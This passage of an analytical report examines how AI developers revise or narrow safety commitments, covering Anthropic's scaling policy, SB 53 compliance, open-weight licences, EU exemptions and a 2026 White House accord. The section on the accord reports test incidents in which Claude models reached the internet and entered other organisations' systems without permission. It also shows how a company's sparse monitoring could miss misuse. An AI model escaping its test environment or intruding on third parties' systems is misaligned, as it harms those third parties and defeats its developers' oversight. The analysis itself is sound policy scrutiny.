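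For that last claim Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which found SL5, RAND's top security standard, "currently not possible". The quotation supports less than it seems to. According to Williams and Freund, the old policy's ASL-4 security standard corresponded to the level below, SL4, which is also roughly what Anthropic now recommends to the industry, though Anthropic had warned that its highest threshold might need something stricter. Karnofsky's argument about time is more relevant. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the next thresholds within two years, and he saw no way to secure the weights against state-backed thieves by then without a pause that might last years.

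He also thinks the old policy was doing harm every day, apart from the pressure it put on capability findings. It drew effort towards protecting model weights and may have led the company to neglect many small, unglamorous security fixes. He expects ambitious but achievable goals to work better, as a runner does better chasing a personal record than a world record.

The central disagreement is about what a pause by one company would achieve. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that "it wouldn’t actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models", as Futurism reports. Whether he is right depends on how others respond, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose five developers each have an independent 2% chance of causing a catastrophe. The total risk is 1 − 0.98⁵, or 9.6%. If one stops and the others don't change course, it falls to 1 − 0.98⁴, or 7.8%. But if the others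 take its customers and speed up, raising each one's risk to 2.5%, the total is 1 − 0.975⁴, which is 9.6% again. Kaplan is right if rivals respond at least that strongly. A somewhat weaker response would be enough if the company that stopped was the most careful of the five, because its pause would remove less risk. But the pause would help if rivals barely responded, or if it frightened governments into acting.

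Williams and Freund take that last possibility seriously because a pause would credibly signal that a company believed its own warnings. Karnofsky expects that in today's politics a pause would make Anthropic look deluded and help its competitors raise money. There is little evidence for either view because no leading developer has tried it.

Critics objected at least as much to the broken expectation as to the new policy. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, treats the change as a question of trust, because Anthropic had abandoned a commitment not to go ahead when that would be dangerous. A commenter under Karnofsky's post recalled Anthropic employees saying, more than a dozen times, that the policy bound the company even if it later wanted to back out. The commenter had long predicted that Anthropic would change its ASL-4 security requirements before it had to meet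 them.

Karnofsky concedes that people easily got this impression and that Anthropic is responsible for it. But he calls the old commitments to pause "implied", which is too weak a word when Anthropic's policy said "we will pause training". The promise was explicit and conditional, and the conditions appeared where a casual reader would miss them. He is more convincing when he says that Anthropic always reserved the right to revise it. He also denies that revision was easy, noting that he began pushing for this one in February 2025 and it took a year.

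A policy on a technology this new has to change. The first version of Anthropic's policy required stronger safeguards once a model showed a certain ability to replicate itself, but by October 2024 the company had decided that the level of ability it had chosen didn't warrant those safeguards. A company that couldn't correct such a mistake would waste effort on the wrong danger. This is a good reason to let companies revise their promises, but it doesn't show that any particular revision corrects a mistake, and a company judging its own revision will tend to conclude that it does.

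The case for Anthropic's revision is clearer when the alternative is rereading the old commitment. Anthropic wrote that it could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 in ways that made compliance easy, but rejected this because it would undermine the policy's spirit. Outsiders would have struggled to prove that such definitions were too weak. Williams and Freund, whose first reaction to version 3.0 was rather negative, came to prefer honesty about constraints to a commitment that Anthropic would not have followed. That seems right to me. They also point out that Anthropic could easily have promised more, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals.

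However, Anthropic can't amend every text it has signed. It wrote in version 2.2 that the policy helped satisfy its Seoul commitments, which include a promise, as a last resort, not to develop or deploy a model above its risk thresholds. Version 3.0 allows for going ahead when the absolute risk from the industry's systems, including Anthropic's, is high. Anthropic could reply that signatories set their own thresholds and may change their approach if they publish the reasons. That is a better defense of changing a threshold than of removing the consequence for crossing one.

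### Amendments just before a rule applies

Some earlier changes attracted less attention but were made closer to the time when the original wording would have applied. In March 2025, Anthropic dropped a commitment to define the evaluations for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below. It explained that dangerous capabilities don't emerge in neat levels. Two months later, it activated ASL-3 safeguards, when the dropped commitment would have required it to have defined the ASL-4 evaluations.

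On 14 May 2025, the same month as the activation, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard. The standard had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Version 2.2 excluded all state-compromised insiders and all "sophisticated" ones, and defined a sophisticated insider as someone who had, or could request, access to systems that process model weights. Because this definition was based on access rather than skill, the standard no longer covered theft by the employees best placed to commit it.

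Anthropic argued that this hardly affected the risk. It said the biological threat it had in mind required many people to have an unguarded model, and that they were more likely to get one through a universal jailbreak (a trick that defeats a model's safeguards on almost any request) than through theft. It also said few employees could steal the weights. But one employee who stole the weights and posted them online would give everyone an unguarded model. Karnofsky defends the lower standard by saying that protection against such employees was unrealistic in the time available. He also reports that staff had disagreed about which standard they were working towards.

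Version 3.0 removes the footnote with the exclusion, but Anthropic didn't restore the wider protection. The company promises to keep its existing ASL-3 safeguards or better ones, so the narrower scope presumably carries over. At the automated research threshold, protection against insiders "with maximal levels of access" is now a recommendation to the industry. Version 3.4, from July 2026, keeps that recommendation.

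OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework allows the company to lower its requirements in a capability area, without amending the framework, if another developer produces a system with High or Critical capability in that area and lacks comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Anthropic's old footnote was looser because it applied even when a rival was only on track to pass a threshold, and it set no minimum for Anthropic's own safeguards.

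The clause makes sense if a rival has put a dangerous model online for anyone to download, because OpenAI's safeguards then prevent little. But the condition about overall risk gets easier to meet as rivals behave worse, since the risk OpenAI adds looks smaller beside the risk they already pose. Anthropic removed its footnote in version 3.0 and made the idea behind it part of the main policy. OpenAI's clause was probably still in force in May 2026, when the company kept the framework alongside its new legal document. By August OpenAI was rewriting the framework, so the clause's future is uncertain.

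### A second document for California

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025, 13 days before SB 53 took effect. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) calls it the first such plan from a major AI company. Anthropic supported the law. In a blog post quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic’s Plan to Comply With State AI Law* (2025), it welcomed the fact that companies' transparency commitments could no longer be "abandoned quietly". Two months later it publicly dropped its pause commitment, which was in a different document.

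SB 53 makes the compliance framework binding, whereas the Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary.

| Subject | Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0 | Compliance framework, under SB 53 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Risks | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI, automated research | Includes cyberattacks, biological and nuclear threats, and loss of control |
| Meaning of "catastrophic" | Plain meaning, such as threats to human existence | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage |
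| Safeguards | Names specific ones, such as classifiers that block dangerous requests | Must describe the company's approach, which the company then has to follow |
| Reports on released models | A full Risk Report every three to six months | A summary of risk assessments with each new frontier model |
| Internal models | Public discussion within 30 days of finding that one poses significant extra risk | Confidential summaries to the state, normally every three months |
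| Outside assessment | Compulsory in narrow circumstances | Must describe how the company uses it |
| Delay | In certain competitive situations | Not required by the act |
| Changes | Board approval, and publication by the effective date | Publication and a justification within 30 days of a material change |
| Enforcement | Company officers, staff complaints and a yearly outside check of procedure | The state |

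Anthropic's more detailed promises are generally in its voluntary policy, while those in its enforceable compliance framework are broader. Publishing a perfunctory Risk Report or missing a Roadmap goal would embarrass Anthropic. If it ignored its compliance framework, the state could take it to court, but only over what Anthropic had chosen to write there. The framework also covers some dangers that the voluntary policy omits, since version 3.0 of the policy removed nuclear and radiological weapons and no longer lists cyber operations even as a capability to watch.

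One reasonable argument for keeping the documents separate is that if every published goal carried a legal penalty, lawyers would delete the ambitious ones, and the public would learn less about what the company was trying to do. But the separation also lets a company build its reputation on the voluntary document while facing legal consequences only under the compliance document. OpenAI has the same arrangement. The voluntary document may still carry some legal risk, because California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack alleges, among other things, that OpenAI broke its own internal policies.

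Putting the voluntary commitments and the compliance framework in one document would not have preserved the pause commitment. SB 53 requires a developer that revises its framework to publish only the new text and a justification, and Anthropic published both for version 3.0 on the day it took effect.

### When the White House promises expire

A promise can also expire without anyone revising it. The companies that signed the White House commitments in July 2023 intended them to last until regulations covering substantially the same issues took effect. SB 53 covers some of those issues, so a signatory could try to argue that some of its promises have already expired.

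The argument is strongest for public reports on new models, which SB 53 requires in some form. It is weaker for red-teaming, because a developer must describe its approach to assessing risk but can largely choose its own tests. It fails for rewards to people who find flaws, marks on AI-made media, and research on cancer or climate change, which the act does not address. It is also unclear whether the promises expire one at a time or all together once regulation covers most of them, and whether a state law counts at all. The companies made the promises to a national administration that wanted binding national rules, so both sides probably meant federal regulation. The accord of September 2026 can't trigger the clause, because it is voluntary.

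The clause refers to the issues that regulations cover, not to how strict they are. A federal law that only required companies to publish a page about their testing would arguably cover the same issue as the promise to have outsiders attack a model before its release, and could replace that promise with a weaker requirement. A signatory also wouldn't have to announce that it considered the promise expired.

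## Open weights and open source

A company can also exempt a model from a safety commitment, and from some legal duties, by publishing it. The exemptions depend on which parts of the model the company publishes and what it calls the release.

A model has open weights if anyone can download its trained parameters, whatever the licence. Open source AI also requires the freedom to use, study, modify and share the system, along with the materials needed to do so. Some companies have called a model open source after publishing little more than its weights, a practice critics call open-washing.

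### What the open-source definition requires

The Open Source Initiative (OSI), whose definition of open-source software is the usual reference, published a definition of open-source AI in October 2024. It requires that anyone be free to use the system for any purpose without asking permission, study how it works, modify it, and share it with or without changes. The developer must also publish the weights, the code and detailed information about the training data so that people can exercise those freedoms.

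The table compares these requirements with three models: Llama 4, which Meta released in April 2025; Mixtral, from the French company Mistral AI; and OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit.

| Part | What the OSI requires | Llama 4 | Mixtral | OLMo |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weights | Published on OSI-approved terms | Published on Meta's own terms | Yes | Yes |
| Code | Everything used to train and run the model | Code to run it | Code to run it | Yes |
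| Training data | A full description, with lists of what others can download or buy | A short summary | Almost nothing | The data itself |
| Training method | No separate document, but the code must fully specify the training | Partly described | Partly described | Yes |
| Licence | Any use, modification and sharing | User limit, banned uses, EU exclusion | Apache 2.0, which allows nearly anything | Apache 2.0 |
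| Result | | Fails | Fails | Passes |

The OSPO Alliance (2025), a group that promotes open-source practice in organisations, agrees on all three in its slides and also gives Pythia and Amber as examples of open source AI. The OSI applies the same test to individual components, so a developer that wants to advertise "open source weights" must also supply the code and data information behind them.

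Llama 4's licence alone would disqualify it as open source. Under Meta's *LLAMA 4 COMMUNITY LICENSE AGREEMENT*, a company needs special permission if its products and those of its affiliates had more than 700 million monthly users in the month before the model's release. Meta counts users only once, so the clause applies to the largest existing rivals but not to a start-up that reaches 700 million a year later. The licence also incorporates a use policy, which bans uses such as generating fake reviews. In that policy, Meta withholds the rights to multimodal Llama 4 models, which handle images as well as text, from people who live in the European Union and companies based there, though they may still use products that others build with the models. Meta attributed the exclusion to "regulatory uncertainties" around the EU's AI Act, according to The Decoder.

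Some of these restrictions are sensible, such as the ban on fake reviews, which burdens few honest users. But a licence that bans some purposes makes every user check whether the developer permits theirs, which open-source licences were meant to avoid.

Mixtral fails for a different reason. Its licence is about as permissive as licences get, but outsiders can't find out what Mistral trained it on. This hardly affects a business that wants to run the model and adapt it to its own documents, but it means researchers can't easily check whether the model saw a benchmark's answers during training.

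### Whether describing the data is enough

The definition requires information about training data, but many people from the open-source world thought it should require the data itself. A programmer can rebuild ordinary software from its source code, and training data looks like the equivalent for a model. One defender of the definition, writing for All Things Open, at first agreed but came to think the analogy was imperfect, because source code contains explicit instructions for a computer while data influences a model only through patterns.

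Developers also can't legally publish some training data, such as hospital patients' records. The definition's supporters want open source medical AI to be possible, so the OSI lets developers withhold data they can't share if they describe it completely, including where it came from and how they selected, labelled and filtered it. The description must be detailed enough for a skilled person to build "a substantially equivalent system".

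Suppose Larkfield trains a model on 10 trillion tokens. Six trillion come from public websites, three trillion from publishers who sell access, and one trillion from its users' private conversations. To comply, it lists the websites, names the publishers and describes the conversations. An outsider could then collect 60% of the data for free and, with enough money, buy another 30%, but couldn't get the conversations. Whether a model rebuilt without them would be substantially equivalent depends on how much they had contributed, and only Larkfield has the data to test that.

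The Open Source Initiative's (OSI) explanations leave some doubt about how much data a developer must hand over. Its definition requires developers to list public data and where to obtain it. A separate OSI page lists "all legally shareable data used in the training process" among the required components. If a developer links to a website that later disappears, the developer has probably still met the definition's wording, even though nobody can get the data any more.

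Other companies would object even to providing a description. Capacity Media's *Show Your Training Data* expected the definition to upset developers that publish models but keep their data secret, and suggested that it might cause problems for Meta. The definition's early supporters included Mozilla, the research laboratory EleutherAI and Bloomberg's engineers.

A description of the training data seems a fair compromise for people who want to modify a model, since they will mostly add their own data, but it is less satisfactory for people who want to check one. If a developer leaves pirated books out of the description, an outsider without the data will have trouble noticing.

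### Licences of the leading models in 2026

Moonshot AI, Meta and Amazon all described their main downloadable models of 2026 as open-weight, so the charge of open-washing fits them less well than it fitted Meta in 2023. But the licences haven't become more generous. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, released Kimi K2 in July 2025 under a lightly modified version of the permissive MIT licence. Willison (2026) describes in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* how the company tightened its terms for Kimi K3 a year later, and credits it with not calling the model open source.

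Under the K3 licence, published by Moonshot AI, most people can use, change and sell the model freely. A company needs a separate agreement before any commercial use if two things are true:

*it or an affiliate sells access to language models as a service AND the group's total revenue exceeds $20 million in any 12 months → separate agreement*

The revenue doesn't have to come from AI. An electronics manufacturer with a small subsidiary that hosts language models would need Moonshot's agreement even to put K3 into an unrelated product. A second clause requires any product with more than 100 million monthly users, or $20 million in *monthly* revenue, to display the name "Kimi K3" prominently. Neither clause applies to purely internal use.

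K3 isn't open source by the OSI's definition, because some companies have to ask permission. The licence's list of what it covers also includes weights, code and documentation, but not training data. It requires users to obey the law but doesn't otherwise ban harmful uses, so its restrictions protect Moonshot's income and do almost nothing to prevent misuse. The newsletter Interconnected describes the wish for income as understandable, given what a model of this size costs to train.

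Amazon released Ergo on 1 December under a licence it wrote itself. Amazon (2026) calls Ergo "a fully open-weights model", but a customer can't tell from "fully" whether the data or the training code is available. Journalists often use such terms more loosely than the companies do. Wallstreetcn's *Kimi K3全面开源* (2026) calls K3 completely open source in its headline, but it also reports that Moonshot published a technical report and three of the software tools it had used in training, which is more than weights alone.

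### Measuring degrees of openness

The OSI's definition is binary, but researchers who study open-washing mostly prefer grades. An early survey, *Opening up ChatGPT* (2023), compared alternatives to ChatGPT by the openness of their data, models, documentation and access. Andreas Liesenfeld and Mark Dingemanse extended the method in 2024 and added image generators. According to *MusGO* (2025), they mark each dimension of a system as closed, partial or fully open. They assessed more than 45 systems on 14 dimensions and found that many of those advertised as open source were open-weight at best. Providers often withheld information about training and fine-tuning data.

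*Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI* (2024) similarly graded 45 language models component by component, and scored each licence by what it allowed, such as commercial use and modification. One overall label can mislead. In *Near to Mid-term Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI* (2024), OpenAI's GPT-2 gets the top grade for its weights but the bottom grade for its training code and data, while EleutherAI's GPT-J gets the top grade for all three.

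Adding the grades together brings the problem back. Suppose an open dimension earns 1 point, a partial one half a point and a closed one nothing. If Larkfield has nine open dimensions, three partial and two closed, its score is

*(9 + 3 × ½) / 14 = 75%*

Larkfield's grade looks respectable even if the two closed dimensions are the training data and the training code, which an auditor needs most. The OSI requires all of its conditions to be met, so Larkfield would fail outright. Grades are more informative for researchers, but a law that grants an exemption needs a cutoff, and companies will try to just meet it.

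### The European exemptions

The "open" label brings a company goodwill, free improvements from outside programmers and wider use. It can also help a company that is short of computing capacity. Krywko (2026), in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, reports that Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers within days of unveiling K3 because it had run out. Once the weights were public, other companies could run the model on their own machines.

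In the European Union, the label can also reduce legal obligations. The AI Act has separate exemptions for AI systems and general-purpose models. The exemption for systems, quoted in Yew and Judge's *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025), covers those released under free and open-source licences. It doesn't apply to systems that are high-risk, fall under the Act's list of banned practices, or have to meet its transparency rules, for instance because they interact with people.

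The exemption for models matters more to the developers in this report. Normally a provider has to keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to businesses that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. A provider from outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. For open-source models, Article 53 of the Act waives the documentation and information duties, and Article 54 waives the duty to appoint a representative. Their providers must still adopt a copyright policy and publish the summary.

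For a model to qualify as open source under the Act, its provider must use a licence that allows access, use, modification and distribution, and must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. The provider doesn't have to publish the training data to qualify, so a model like Mixtral can be open source under European law but not under the OSI's definition.

The exemption disappears if a model poses systemic risk, which the Act presumes above its compute threshold, so the label probably brings very little benefit for the strongest downloadable models. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reports that Moonshot's newest model has about 104 billion active parameters. By the usual estimate, a model of that size crosses the European threshold after about 16 trillion training tokens, a plausible amount for a leading model.

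In guidelines from July 2025, the European Commission explained which licences it considers free and open-source. A licence doesn't qualify if it limits the model to research or non-commercial use, forbids redistribution, restricts companies above a certain number of users, or requires a separate commercial licence for particular uses. A developer may still require credit, insist that modified versions carry the same terms, and add narrow, proportionate restrictions for safety. A developer loses the open-source exemption if it charges for the model, or if it makes access depend on buying support or handing over personal data, unless the data are used for security. It can sell optional extras alongside a free version and keep the exemption.

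On this reading, Llama 4 doesn't qualify because of its 700-million-user clause, and Kimi K3 doesn't qualify because some companies need a separate agreement. The guidelines don't bind the courts, but they make relabelling much harder because the Commission looks at the licence's clauses, whatever Meta calls Llama in a press release. The Commission also tolerates safety restrictions more than the OSI does, which gives developers a reason to keep a ban on weapons and drop a ban on competitors.

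### "Unreleased" weights in the White House promises

Publishing a model can reduce a company's paperwork under the European Act, but it ends a security duty under the 2023 White House commitments. The third commitment, in the September version published by the White House, is to "protect proprietary and unreleased model weights". For models in scope, a company must limit access to staff whose jobs require it, watch for insider threats, and keep the weights in a secure environment "to reduce the risk of unsanctioned release".

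Suppose Larkfield plans to publish a model's weights on Friday. If a thief takes them on Thursday, Larkfield may have broken this promise. Once Larkfield releases the weights to everyone, including the thief, the promise no longer applies, even though the danger from a malicious user is the same on both days.

This is nonetheless an honest limit. A company cannot guard weights that anyone may download, and "unsanctioned" implies that a company may sanction a release. The people involved also knew that one signatory published its weights. Meta announced Llama 2 on 18 July 2023, three days before making the July commitments. Fortune (2023) reported that Mark Zuckerberg praised open source in the announcement, although Llama 2 already had the 700-million-user clause.

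The word "unreleased" could describe either the weights or the model. If it describes the model, a company that sells access to a model while keeping the weights secret could say it had released the model and no longer needed to protect the weights. The heading of the promise suggests otherwise, since it pairs "unreleased" with "proprietary". The body also requires companies to protect the weights as they would their most valuable trade secrets, and the weights of a model on sale are among the most valuable an AI company has. The phrase "weights that the company has not made public" would have avoided the ambiguity.

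The promises on red-teaming and public reports still apply when a company publishes a model's weights. They matter more for a downloadable model, because the company can act on what the testers find only before release.

### Inspection and recall

*Opening up ChatGPT* links openness to transparency, reproducibility and quality control. Outsiders with the weights can run any test they like without permission, so a developer can't cut off a critic. Their copy also won't change or disappear when the developer retires the product. Openness also spreads power. Willison found seven companies already offering K3 through the marketplace OpenRouter, and a government or university that distrusts all of them can run its own copy. Wallstreetcn quotes Moonshot as saying that a broad, open ecosystem suits a technology as far-reaching as artificial general intelligence.

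The main objection to releasing weights is that the developer can't take them back. K3 occupies 1.56 terabytes, so a one-gigabit-per-second connection can copy it in about three and a half hours. After that, Moonshot can't withdraw it, monitor who uses it or repair a fault in copies that belong to others. Many safety frameworks depend on these abilities. Anthropic's old promise to withdraw a model whose safeguards fell short, for example, would have little effect on a model that people had already downloaded.

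Suppose a fault in a model causes the same amount of harm every day and the developer discovers it after 30 days. Withdrawing a hosted model at that point limits the harm to 30 days' worth. If people keep using downloaded copies for two years, the total harm is about 24 times as large. Outside inspection might uncover the fault sooner, perhaps after ten days, but that doesn't remove it from anyone's copy. Early discovery mainly helps defenders prepare and developers avoid the same fault in their next model.

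Developers can reduce the danger before release. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Moonshot cut hacking data before it published the model's weights. Chen (2026) reports in *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions* that Meta gave its model extra safety training and said the model met the thresholds of the company's internal risk framework. Both measures probably help, but anyone with enough computing power can train a downloaded model further and may be able to restore what the developer removed.

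Much of the disagreement is about marginal risk, the danger a release adds to what people could already do without it. A release adds little risk if a comparable model is already available for download, but existing models don't justify releasing one that is clearly stronger. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) reports that an earlier expert workshop called for more research on marginal risk.

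In 2026 the size of the gap between open and closed models was hard to establish. Willison (2026) reports in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model scored 55 on a general index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, against 58 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 53 for GPT-6 Astra. On Amazon's private set of software tasks, the same three models scored 58.6, 85.3 and 80.8. Amazon had a commercial interest in its test, where Ergo beat every other open-weight model. But it had kept the tasks out of Ergo's training data, and a gap of more than 20 points is hard to dismiss. Amazon's results conflict with the index, which suggests that K3.1 Pro made frontier ability available to everyone.

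Companies' positions aren't consistent either. *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Meta released Muse Spark Open but withheld its stronger model, Muse Wonder, for reasons of "security and performance". Caixin's *开闭源之争再起* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Google joined a letter led by Nvidia's chief executive in support of open models, and that Anthropic declined to sign it. Earlier that month, according to Krywko, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, Dean Ball, had argued that a world dominated by open-weight models could end in "full AI communism". Meta's approach of releasing weaker models and withholding stronger ones seems the most defensible, as long as the company tests the open model as if it could never correct a mistake.

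### Open release as a way to shape regulation

Yew and Judge argue that companies also present open models as a public good that deserves protection from regulators, then use the goodwill to direct regulation towards voluntary standards that industry controls. The vagueness of "open source" helps companies do this, because they can supply their own definition and benefit from any exemption lawmakers attach to the term.

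Yew and Judge's clearest evidence concerns lobbying. In 2021 Google asked the EU to exempt open-source software from the AI Act because it was "critically important to AI innovation", and the final Act contained an exemption. The AI Alliance, whose members include Meta, IBM and Oracle, asked California for open-source exceptions throughout SB 1047, an earlier safety bill. Yew and Judge also point out that several news outlets repeated Meta's disputed description of Llama as open source. They worry that such repetition could help Meta qualify for a legal category with lighter rules.

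This shows that companies sought exemptions, but not that they published models in order to get them. Yew and Judge don't claim that openness has no benefits. University researchers and small non-profits wanted some of the same exemptions for good reasons. A group like the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes its data and code, has less to hide from a regulator, and it has fewer lawyers to write documentation.

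The European outcome was also less favourable to the companies than the argument implies. Google asked for a clear exclusion and got one with large exceptions. The Commission's guidelines then disqualified licences like Llama's, two years after Meta first used the open-source label.

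## Pledges made by and with governments

Governments sign voluntary pledges alongside companies and make promises about how they will use their own powers. The most prominent joint pledge of 2026 is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump signed on 29 September with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Amazon and Microsoft, which also build large models, did not sign.

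The accord's title is broader than it sounds. On the same day, Trump signed an order replacing the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", according to The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). A signatory therefore can't sensibly argue that the accord concerns only machines cleverer than people, especially as its text is about "frontier models". But the text doesn't define "frontier models", so the old dispute over which models count as frontier could resume.

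### "Should", "will" and "committed"

The accord has one page of text and one of signatures. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, Connor Martin quotes the accord's central phrase, "we believe each company should implement" four layers of controls and audits. Martin used to negotiate binding security agreements with companies for the US Treasury, and says any government lawyer would strike out "believe" and "should" because nobody can prove them false. On Martin's reading, "will" appears only near the end, where the companies promise they "will meet regularly to establish standards and best practices".

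webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes a closing sentence in which the signatories call the controls and audits critical, whether or not any law requires them, and add that "each of our companies are committed to doing this". "This" most naturally means carrying out the controls and audits. A signatory that did nothing would therefore have broken its word, and the accord's use of "should" would be a poor excuse. But the sentence sets no date and doesn't make any of the four layers more precise.

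### The least that each layer requires

| Layer | What the accord leaves open | The least a company could do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Robust internal controls during training and deployment | How robust, and what happens after a bad result | Run a few automated tests and file the results |
| An internal team that checks the controls | Its size, seniority and powers | Give three existing employees the job, with no power to delay a launch |
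| An independent external auditor or evaluator | Who counts as independent, what they may see, how often they return and who reads the report | Pay a small consultancy for one confidential review |
| An independent committee of the board | Independent of whom, and how often it meets | Add an item to an existing committee's yearly agenda |

The first layer contains both the weakest and the strongest wording in the accord. It says companies should monitor their models' capabilities and alignment (whether a model behaves as its developer intends) in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. A company could meet this commitment by monitoring a dangerous ability for months without acting on it. Most safety frameworks at least name a level at which the company has to act.

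But the same layer includes a promise about results, that companies will ensure their models don't hack or access technical systems in unintended ways. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, connects this promise to incidents at three of the signatories. Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models got onto the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta and OpenAI had disclosed test incidents of their own. Another such break-in would look like a breach of the promise. The company's best defence would rest on the word "unintended", since it knows better than anyone what it intended. If it told a model to break into a test network and the model went through a third party's server on the way, it could say that it had intended the attack and merely failed to foresee the route.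 That argument is weak, because the third party never agreed to any of it.

In the second layer, the internal team makes sure that the controls are "operating as intended". This makes the company's own design the standard. Suppose Larkfield designs its monitoring to check one conversation in 10,000, chosen at random. If a criminal needs 20 conversations to plan an attack, the chance that Larkfield checks any of them is

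*1 − (1 − 1/10,000)²⁰ ≈ 0.2%*

The team could truthfully report that the monitoring works as intended, and so could the outside auditor, because the third layer uses the same standard. An auditor with a good reputation might insist on looking beyond that standard, but Human Resources Director's *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too* (2026) points out that the accord names no auditors, so each company picks its own. An auditor's findings also depend on access, which the accord doesn't guarantee.

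The fourth layer may matter most, mainly because of directors' legal duties to their company rather than the layer's wording. Once directors have read a report of a serious fault, they can't easily plead ignorance. The weak point is the word "independent". Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes at Meta, for example, so he could replace the members of a committee even if none of them were executives.

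The accord avoids one problem with earlier pledges. Its controls apply during training as well as deployment, so a company cannot escape them by calling a launch a preview. A company would also have little reason to try, because the accord's minimum requirements are so easy to meet.

### The dates agreed in December

The September text had no deadlines. The White House published some on 3 December 2026, after the six companies met with the Super Intelligence Force, the administration's AI task force. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the force, and its members include the vice president and the treasury secretary (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). The first two columns below are based on Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

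| Deadline | Commitment | What would satisfy it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Naming the team |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | A signed contract |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | A published page with dates, however distant |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place | A standard that the company sets for itself |
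| 31 January 2027 | "Aim" to have an independent committee of directors meet and check compliance | An honest attempt to arrange a meeting |

The second and last rows contain the weakest commitments. As Stan notes, the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, and a company that only "aims" to hold a meeting breaks no promise if it never holds one. The order of events is also odd, because an auditor hired on 31 December would have a month before the board committee meets, so the committee will probably conduct its first review of compliance without a finished audit.

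The internal team's task, in the first row, also changes slightly. In September the team was supposed to check the controls and see that someone fixed the problems. By December its stated task was to monitor model safety, which is closer to what the controls themselves do. The change may only reflect loose summarising in a short public statement, but a company that wanted a weaker team could cite the December wording.

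Larkfield could keep all five commitments on time without making its models any safer than they were in September. On 31 December, it names three employees as its safety team, signs a contract for an audit to start the following autumn, and publishes a roadmap that schedules its main controls for 2028. In January, it adopts a two-page standard for those controls and tries to arrange a directors' meeting, but the directors are unavailable and the meeting is moved to the spring.

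The dates are still an improvement. Before December, nobody could have said when a signatory was late. Now a company with no auditor on 1 January will have missed a public deadline, and reporters can check by asking for the auditor's name. One more line could have set a date for the first completed audit, which would have been more useful than the other four commitments combined.

### The case for self-policing

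In *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, Robles (2026) reports that the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and argued that frontier models are so complex that it is "very hard" for anyone to come in and understand them. He said separately that the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA would deal with people who misuse the technology.

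The executives mostly presented the accord as a beginning. Duball quotes Zuckerberg as saying it isn't the only thing the companies will ever do, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia as seeing "no conflict" between innovation and safety. Dario Amodei of Anthropic was more guarded, speaking of "very real risks" and saying that ways to address them were still under discussion. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) calls the accord in many ways a positive step towards a standard for self-regulation, but lists questions it leaves open.

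The best argument for this approach is probably its speed. Congress was at an impasse, and the House speaker said technology had made the House's earlier AI report obsolete. The accord produced its first deadlines in about nine weeks. The signatories also wrote that it might make sense to turn the steps into law over time, so the accord could serve as a trial run for a statute.

Trump's point about complexity is weaker. It is a good reason for companies to design their own controls, since they know the models best. But the accord's third layer assumes that a qualified outsider can examine those controls. If an auditor whom the company pays can do this, one who answers to the government presumably can too.

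Martin's main objection in the Council on Foreign Relations article is that a company will move staff and computing power from capability to safety only if the next dollar spent on safety earns as much as a dollar spent on capability, and the accord does nothing to change that. Anthropic, the signatory that talks most about risk, had an operating loss of $8 billion in 2025 on revenue of $4.6 billion, so it has little room for spending that brings in no customers. Some businesses will surely pay more for a model with a clean audit, but they would need to see the audit, and the accord doesn't require anyone to publish it.

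Duball noticed that Trump left the Federal Trade Commission off his list of agencies. That omission may matter because the commission can act against companies that deceive consumers. If a signatory advertised independently audited controls that it didn't have, the commission would be the obvious body to make a moral duty legally enforceable.

The government itself promised almost nothing in the accord, although the president signed it. Martin raises one possible exception. American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, and Amodei had asked the government in September to waive those restrictions so that laboratories could cooperate on safety. Trump's signature under a promise to meet regularly might signal that federal enforcers would not act against such cooperation. Martin thinks this is unclear, and a company would be unwise to rely on it, because such a signal wouldn't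 bind the next administration and private parties can also bring antitrust cases.

### A promise not to license

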